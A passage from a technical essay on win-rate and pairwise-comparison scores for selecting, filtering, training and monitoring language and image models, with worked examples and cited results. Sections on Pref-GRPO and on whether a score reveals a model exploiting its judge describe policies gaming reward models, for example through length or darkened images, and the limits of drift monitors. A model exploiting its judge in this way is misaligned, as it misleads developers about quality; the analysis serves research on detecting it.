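| Selection method | Comparisons over all tasks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | none | 52.6% |
| 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
| All pairs | 13,111 | 67.4% |

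Using one pivot achieved 89% of the improvement with 20% of the comparisons. The remaining difference of 1.6 points equals between one and two tasks, so the experiment can't show precisely how much the missing comparisons would improve the result. It does suggest that the unequal opponents in the pivot method do little harm here.

In this experiment, the judge reads two attempts together and rates each. Kwok and colleagues rescale the ratings to between 0 and 1 and apply the logistic function to their difference to get a win probability. Every probability therefore lies between 0.27 and 0.73, which limits the influence of any single comparison. The probabilities need not behave like those of a Bradley-Terry model, despite the similar formula, because an attempt's rating can change with the attempt beside it.

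Tomihari and Ichikawa (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, applied this kind of selection to smaller batches of three to five candidates, using two models and eight benchmarks. Accuracy was higher than when taking the first candidate in 11 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, lower in three and the same in two, with an average gain of 1.3 points. Each model judged its own responses, and several benchmarks left little room for improvement. Selection can't do better than the best candidate in the batch, so their own method uses the judge's criticisms to write new candidates when the existing ones look poor.

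The question put to the judge can matter more than the format. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran knockout tournaments among eight candidate solutions. A judge model compared each pair using five prompts, each about one aspect, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when GPT-5.2 wrote the candidates and GPT-5 mini judged them. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and the chess task is to complete a legal move.

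| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | Chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 52.7 |
| Separate approval of each candidate on five aspects | 78.0 | 36.6 | 62.0 |
| Knockout, five votes on "which is better?" | 69.3 | 31.2 | 61.7 |
| Knockout, one vote on each of five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 70.0 |

Comparing candidates worked better than approving them one at a time when both methods used the same aspects, although the difference on HMMT was only three problems. But a knockout with a general question did worse than separate approvals, so pairwise comparison alone doesn't explain the success. Developers can also change what counts as better by changing the aspects. Adding a conciseness aspect with three times the normal weight shortened the selected AIME solutions by 16% for GPT-5.2, with little loss of accuracy.

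On the chess task, Guan and Du also compared all 28 pairs of candidates for each problem and selected the candidate with the most wins. This solved 75.7% of the problems, against 70.0% for the knockout. At least one of the eight candidates was correct on only 80% of problems, so the extra comparisons recovered more than half of the solvable problems that the knockout had missed. Guan and Du still prefer the knockout because it needs a quarter as many matches.

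A rough calculation shows why comparing all pairs did better than a knockout. The panel chose the correct solution in 87.9% of mixed pairs. If only one of the eight candidates is correct and errors are independent, it wins the three matches needed in a knockout 68% of the time. With all pairs, it wins about 6.2 of its seven matches on average, while the incorrect candidates win about 3.1 each, so it can usually lose a match and still come first. The proof by Hanneke and colleagues requires it to win all seven, which would happen only 41% of the time.

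Guan and Du also report that the individual aspect judges ordered 89% to 98% of triples without a cycle. Like the earlier counts of cycles, these percentages don't imply that win counts, average win rates and knockouts select the same candidate.

Comparisons can also be worse than separate scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested ways to choose the best of four candidates and measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that each method achieved. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, scoring each candidate separately recovered 26.2%, while comparing all six pairs recovered 12.3% and used 2.4 times as many tokens. In a pilot with GPT-5 on only 40 prompts, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. With six calls for six pairs, the judge saw each pair in only one order, so position bias may have contributed. The paper also found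 large gains from comparisons when there were only two candidates, and concludes that the benefit depends on the judge and the setting.

### Scores rise with the number of candidates

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* quantifies its effect for any score that doesn't produce ties. If a response scores higher than a share u of the model's responses, and the model rarely writes the same text twice, best-of-N multiplies the probability of giving that response by about N u^(N−1). With 16 candidates, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely and one at the 90th percentile about three times as likely, while a median response is almost never selected. Changing the reference used to compute win rates therefore doesn't affect the selection if the responses stay in the same order.

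The selected response therefore also scores higher than a new sample from the same model with probability N/(N + 1), or 94% for 16 candidates. This holds for any score of this kind, including a useless one, so a high score for the winner is no evidence that the selection works. In the paper's experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a reward model's score for the selected answer kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell. A larger batch is more likely to contain a response that the judge overrates.

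Noise in the estimates has a similar effect. Suppose 16 candidates each have a true score of 0.5, and the developer estimates each score from 25 separate votes. The standard error of each estimate is 0.1, and the highest of the 16 estimates will be about 0.68 on average. To find out how good the winner is, the developer has to compare it with reference responses not used to select it.

### Rewarding the share of the batch a sample beats

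Swamy and colleagues reward each response for the share of the other samples it beats. Because the other samples are independent draws from the current policy π, this reward is an unbiased but noisy estimate of s_π(y), the response's win-rate score with π as the reference. Some of the noise comes from which other samples happen to be in the batch, as in the batches of eight where the number of copies of c determined whether a or b scored higher. Averaging over many batches reduces this noise.

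Rewards within a batch are always relative. If one sample wins a comparison, another loses it, so the rewards of eight samples add up to four whether all of them are excellent or all of them are wrong. This can be useful on hard prompts, because comparisons can still favor the closest of eight incorrect answers, while a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one can't distinguish between them. But comparisons can also favor the incorrect answer that sounds most convincing, and the rewards don't show that the whole batch failed.

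### What happens when the samples are nearly equal

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, brought this reward to models that generate images from text. They use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that samples a group of outputs for each prompt and converts each reward into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

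They argue that this goes wrong when a reward model scores each image separately. Images for the same prompt often look alike and get nearly the same score, so the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large advantages, which they call "illusory advantage". The policy then learns to exploit the reward model's small biases. With one reward model the images became oversaturated, and with another they became unnaturally dark while their scores kept rising.

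To fix this, they compare every pair of images in the group with a pairwise preference model and use each image's win rate as its reward. Win rates spread out between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation is larger. On their own benchmark of 600 prompts, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, they report improvements of 5.84% overall, 12.69% for rendering text in images and 12.04% for prompts that require logical reasoning.

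The larger spread can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by it. If a judge puts eight images in a strict order, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The best image then gets an advantage of 1.53 and the worst −1.53. Eight evenly spaced scores from an ordinary reward model give the same advantages, whether they run from 3.50 to 3.57 or from 1 to 8. Win rates don't make the updates smaller when the images are nearly equal.

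Win rates limit the effect of outliers. If seven images have almost identical scores and one scores slightly higher, the higher one can get an advantage of up to 2.65. With win rates that follow a strict order, it gets 1.53 however far ahead it is. Replacing each image's score with the share of the group that scores lower would give the same benefit without a pairwise model, but it would keep any mistakes in how the original scores order the images.

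The rest of the case for comparisons depends on the judge getting close pairs right more often. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that it does, since deciding which of two similar images is better is usually more reliable than giving each a precise score. They add that if the advantages were only made smaller, the policy would still be trained toward unreliable score differences, just more slowly. But a pairwise judge can have small biases too. If two images differ only in brightness and the judge consistently picks the darker one, a yes-or-no verdict counts that slight bias as a full win.

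Using probabilities instead of verdicts would help, but only without dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every comparison in a group has a win probability between 0.48 and 0.52, each win rate is within 0.02 of the average, which correctly indicates that there is little to learn from the group. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this information. It also amplifies noise. If the judge decided every comparison among eight images by tossing a coin, the win rates would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, and dividing by it would produce advantages as large on average as those from a clear order.

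### A reward that cannot show progress

Developers usually watch the average reward to see whether training is working. Within-batch win rates always average 1/2, so that average can't show progress, and the group mean that GRPO subtracts is always the same constant.

The reward of an individual response does change, because the reference moves with the policy. Suppose training starts with a policy that writes a, b and c equally often. At first b has the highest score, 0.60, so training favors b most. Once the weight of c falls below 2/9, a scores higher than b. If the policy writes a and b equally often and never c, a scores 0.55 and b 0.45. Once the policy writes only a, b scores 0.40, which is below average, even though the response itself is the same as at the start.

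In this case the moving reference corrects the early preference for b, and training that follows the reward closely ends with the response that wins every head-to-head vote. But if the preferences form a cycle, a moving reference can lead the policy from one response to the next and back to where it started, with each response looking like an improvement over the one before. The average reward would be 1/2 throughout, just as it would be if the policy were steadily improving.

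To measure progress, the developer needs a separate comparison with something fixed, such as stored responses from the initial policy. This comparison can also mislead. In the example, b still outscores a against the initial policy, so the move from b to a would look like a decline.

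## Filtering responses and monitoring a model over time

Best-of-N sampling only needs to rank responses to one prompt. Filtering needs a threshold that means the same thing on every prompt, and monitoring a model needs a scale that stays fixed over time, but the win-rate score guarantees neither. A score of 0.7 means that a response beats the reference 70% of the time on that prompt, which a poor response can do if the reference is weak.

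### The same threshold on two prompts

Suppose a judge always prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one and is evenly split between two correct ones. On an easy factual question, the reference model is always right, so a correct answer scores 0.5. On a hard mathematics problem, the reference model writes nonsense 80% of the time and a polished but wrong proof otherwise. Another polished but wrong proof beats the nonsense every time and ties with the other wrong proofs, so it scores 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Filtering with a cut-off of 0.7 would keep this wrong proof and reject the correct answer to the factual question.

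More generally, if the reference is right with probability p, a correct answer scores 1 − p/2. This score reaches 0.7 only if p is at most 0.6, so the filter rejects every correct answer to any question the reference gets right more than 60% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 keeps those answers but lets in even more wrong answers to hard questions.

Ordinary rewards have a similar problem, because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a free constant for each prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends an extra calibration step before using such a reward for safety gating. The win-rate score removes the free constant by setting the reference's average to 1/2 on every prompt, but this treats the reference as equally good on all of them.

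*Poolwise* tested how well reward thresholds carry over to new data. For five of six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one part of HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, kept 26% to 35% of another part. The same thresholds kept 46% to 60% of the responses in a second dataset, HelpSteer2. Adjusting the rewards with reference responses did not clearly improve on the raw rewards. This is plausible because subtracting a prompt's average reward also removes any real difference between prompts with mostly good responses and prompts with mostly bad ones. Thresholds fitted to limit the share of unhelpful responses carried over better. For four of the six models, that share stayed within five percentage points of its original value.

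### Giving the threshold a fixed meaning

Keeping only the best response to each prompt lets a developer avoid comparisons across prompts, but it keeps a bad response when all of them are bad and discards good ones when several are good. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), which compared models in pairs, evaluators could answer "both fail", and this made up 14.4% of verdicts in one comparison and 18.8% in another. If evaluators had been forced to choose, they would have named a winner in each of those cases.

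Another remedy is to add an absolute check. *FineInstructions* (2026) has a judge model rate each synthetic training example from 1 to 5 and keeps those rated at least 4. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) found that selecting preference pairs only by the gap between their two responses produced worse models than also requiring high quality. A pair can have a large gap even when both responses are bad. An absolute check can also fail, since a judge that misses the flaw in a polished proof may rate it highly.

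A third option is to use references of known quality. For each prompt, the developer prepares a response that is just good enough to keep, so a score above 0.5 means most raters prefer the new response to a barely acceptable one. In the example above, using a correct proof as the reference would give the wrong proof a score of 0. This works for a fixed set of prompts, but nobody can prepare references for prompts users haven't written yet. A single reference can also distort the comparison between candidates, as in the earlier case where 90% of raters preferred the lower-scoring of two responses.

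Raters could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not limit comparisons to a single prompt. If rewards follow a normal distribution, pairs from different prompts differ more in reward on average, which makes them easier to label correctly. The reference could then be one fixed pool of prompts with their answers, and a score of 0.7 would mean beating 70% of that pool, whatever the prompt. But raters may have no settled view on whether a perfect answer to a trivial question is better than a partial answer to a hard one.

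Finally, developers can use comparisons to train a judge that scores responses one at a time. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write a critique of a single response and then score it. For each training pair, the model scores both responses several times. In one version, the reward for each of the chosen response's scores is the share of the rejected response's scores that it exceeds. The trained judge outperformed earlier judges of this kind by an average of 2.8% on three benchmarks. Its scores don't depend on which other candidates are present, but they may not be comparable across prompts. Each training comparison is between responses to the same prompt, so adding two points to all the scores for one prompt would leave the rewards unchanged.

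### Training data selected by comparison

*Crowd Comparative Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the per-prompt approach by generating four responses to each instruction, having GPT-4o compare them in pairs, and fine-tuning models on the response with the most wins. With 10,000 instructions, Llama 3.1 8B's two AlpacaEval 2 scores were 19.9 and 17.2, compared with 12.8 and 12.5 when it was fine-tuned on a randomly chosen response. Qwen 2.5 7B improved less, from 21.4 and 13.7 to 22.7 and 16.4. With only 1,000 instructions, the AlpacaEval scores barely changed, and both models did slightly worse on MT-Bench. AlpacaEval also uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, so some of the improvement may reflect preferences the two judges share.

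The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar step in training a coding model. A judge ranks candidate responses to a request by comparing every pair, and a separate check tests whether solutions work. After fine-tuning on the ranked data, the model reportedly used clearer language and a more consistent style.

*Arena Learning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used comparisons to select prompts as well as responses. It compared responses from its model, WizardLM-β, with those from three stronger models on 30,000 prompts. Llama 3 70B rated the responses from 1 to 10, and when WizardLM-β lost, the winning response became a training example. Raising the lead required of the winning response from 0 to 3 points cut the data to 14,600 examples, but the trained model's Elo rating rose from 1047 to 1117. A 70-point Elo advantage corresponds to a win rate of about 60%.

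The choice of opponent mattered more than the selection method. With 10,000 examples each, selection by comparison gave a rating of 1108, random selection 1072, and the best alternative method 1096. The rating was 924 with only the weakest of the three opponents, 1028 with only the strongest, and 1117 with all three. Stronger opponents also write better training examples, so selection doesn't explain the whole difference. The same Llama model selected the data and judged the results, which may have inflated the gains.

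A developer who wants to know where the current model is worse than an available alternative doesn't need to know how good either is in absolute terms, so a relative score is the right score to use.

In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) use the model being trained as a changing reference. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and it makes the chosen response more likely even if that response is poor. To prevent this, their method has the model write a new response to each prompt before every pass through the data. If a reward model scores the new response above the chosen one, the method permanently drops the pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, this raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model from 54% to 63% on helpfulness data and from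 89% to 94% on harmlessness data.

A general preference model could make the same decision by checking whether the new response beats the chosen one with probability above 1/2. Each decision involves only one prompt, so it doesn't require a common scale. But repeating the test makes it much stricter. A chosen response that outscores 90% of the model's responses passes one check 90% of the time, but passes all ten of ten checks only 35% of the time, even if the model never improves.

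Comparing every item in a large pool takes a lot of compute, so *MetaCurate* (2026), a method for selecting records of coding agents at work, compares only a sample. A judge decides which of two records would be more useful for fine-tuning, and the method searches for a filter that scores records one at a time and matches as many of these verdicts as possible. The chosen filter then scores the whole pool without further comparisons.

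### Tracking a model against a frozen reference

To monitor a model with win rates, a developer fixes a set of prompts, the reference's responses to them and the judge. Each new version answers the same prompts, and the developer plots its mean win-rate score. For example, Luo and colleagues compared successive versions of their larger model with GPT-4o. The starting version won 8% of comparisons, and after each of three rounds of training the model won 22%, 27% and 34%.

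The model's Elo rating, computed from battles with 31 other models, rose by 429 points in the first round but only 31 in the next two combined. In contrast, almost half of the rise in its win rate against GPT-4o came in the last two rounds. The win-rate scale explains part of this difference, because early improvements raise the win rate only slightly when the reference is much stronger. But even in log-odds, a third of the gain against GPT-4o came in the last two rounds, compared with 7% of the gain in Elo.

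A deployed model gets new prompts every week, so the developer has to keep the reference model running to answer them. The mean score also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on writing and 0.5 on mathematics. If the share of mathematics prompts rises from 20% to 40%, the mean falls from 0.82 to 0.74, although the model hasn't changed. Reporting each category separately, or giving the categories fixed weights, avoids this.

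As the model improves, a fixed reference becomes weak by comparison, and the scores bunch near 1. If each version adds 1 to the log-odds of beating the reference on every prompt, the scores go from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, so steady progress looks like a plateau. Declines become just as hard to see. With one vote on each of 1,000 prompts, losing the first gain would lower the score by about 11 standard errors, but losing the last would lower it by only 2.3.

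The developer eventually has to choose a stronger reference, which breaks the series. A model that scored 0.98 against the old reference might score 0.60 against the new one. If a Bradley-Terry model holds, the developer can join the two series by adding the log-odds of the new reference beating the old one to the log-odds of each new score. Otherwise, the result may be badly wrong. It is safer to score several versions of the model against both references and show the two series side by side.

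Replacing the judge has a similar effect, and the choice of judge can matter about as much as the choice of reference, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found for rankings. If the developer has stored the old versions' responses, the new judge can score them all again. The developer can also use stored responses to check whether a judge it doesn't control has changed. If the score of a fixed set of responses against the frozen reference moves by more than the usual noise, the judge has changed, since everything else is the same.

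### Three versions that each beat the last

Even when everything else is frozen, a model's score can fall when a new version beats the previous one. In the earlier 2/3 cycle, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1. Suppose version 1 of a model always answers y3, version 2 always answers y2 and version 3 always answers y1.

| Reference | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| previous version | – | 0.67 | 0.67 |
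| version 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| version 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| version 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| equal mix of all three | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each version beats its predecessor, and every figure in the table is correct, but the trend depends on the reference. With version 1 as the reference, the score rises and then falls below where it started, while with version 2 the same three models seem to improve steadily.

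Joining the series with log-odds also fails here. Version 3 beats version 2 with odds of 2 to 1, and version 2 beats version 1 with the same odds. Multiplying the odds gives 4 to 1, or a predicted score of 0.80 for version 3 against version 1, but the actual score is 0.33.

Xu and colleagues found no such cycles among the average win rates of 20 models, so a falling score more likely has an ordinary cause, such as a worse model. The developer can check by comparing the new version directly with its predecessor. If the new version wins but scores lower against the frozen reference, comparing all pairs of stored versions will show whether there is a cycle.

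### Can the score reveal that a model is exploiting its judge?

Training can teach a model to exploit errors in its preference model, for example by writing longer answers because the preference model overrates length. If the same preference model computes the monitoring score, that score will rise even if the responses are no better. The developer therefore needs to monitor the model with a judge that doesn't make the same errors, with human votes, or with tasks whose answers can be checked.

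In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) compared each of two trained models with the same frozen reference, GPT-4-turbo, on AlpacaEval 2.0. One was trained with an earlier method that uses the preference model's overall score, and the other with their own method, GPRL, and a larger preference model.

| Training method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
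|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| GPRL | 48.3% | 56.5% | 1,600 |

The win rates are practically equal, but the first model's responses are 61% longer. The length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's preference for long answers, differ by almost 19 points. The benchmark's designers could make this adjustment because they already knew about the length bias, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that nobody had thought of.

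### Monitoring each dimension of preference

GPRL checks for exploitation inside the preference model, which is the General Preference embedding Model described earlier. In this model, each pair of coordinates produces its own comparison score. Umer and colleagues use three pairs and treat them as separate dimensions of quality, which they describe roughly as helpfulness against verbosity, factual accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

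For each prompt, the policy generates eight responses. The method compares every response with the other seven on each dimension, rescales each dimension to the same spread, and adds the results to get the training signal. Without the rescaling, the dimension with the largest differences would dominate the sum.

The drift monitor uses the scores before rescaling. Let α_l be dimension l's share of the total variance among responses. The monitor measures how far these shares have moved from their values at the start of training:

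D(t) = Σ α_l(t) log(α_l(t) / α_l(0)).

If the three shares start equal, D reaches the threshold of 0.2 when one grows to about 64% and the other two split the rest equally. A controller then lowers the weight of dimensions whose share has grown, raises the weight of the others, and strengthens the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. For example, with shares of 70%, 15% and 15%, a single correction would change the weights from 1 each to about 0.56, 1.22 and 1.22.

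The table shows the length-controlled win rate after each pass through the training data, with an 8-billion-parameter preference model.

| Controller | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |

The controller seems to prevent most of the decline, but the monitor is less convincing as an alarm. Without the controller, the win rate fell by three points between the second and third passes, while the drift measured at the end of each pass rose only from 0.04 to 0.11. The drift had passed 0.2 by the end of the fifth pass, when the win rate was already eight points below its peak. A developer watching the trend might have noticed the decline sooner, but an outside judge would have shown it directly.

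It is also unclear how the controller helped by the third pass if drift was so low without it. Even a threshold of 0.4 raised the win rate after three passes from 52.8% to 55.6%. Drift may have briefly exceeded the threshold during training, or some of the difference may be chance. A threshold of 0.05 gave 52.4%, slightly worse than no controller. Umer and colleagues explain that ordinary learning also concentrates variance in the dimensions that matter for the prompts, so correcting early removes real progress.

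The monitor also can't detect a flaw that the preference model doesn't represent, as Umer and colleagues acknowledge. And because it measures differences among the responses in a batch, it can miss a flaw they all share. Once a policy makes every response long, the responses differ little in length, so a dimension that tracks length may have a smaller share of the variance than at the start. If the controller were active, it would then increase that dimension's weight.

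Combining the two approaches would address the second problem. A developer could split the mean log-odds against a frozen reference into one part for each dimension and plot each part over time. If a model became more verbose and less accurate, both parts would change, even if the changes canceled in the total. Storing each version's average vector for every prompt would also let the developer compute the mean log-odds between any two versions without running the preference model again, so looking for cycles like the one above would take little compute.
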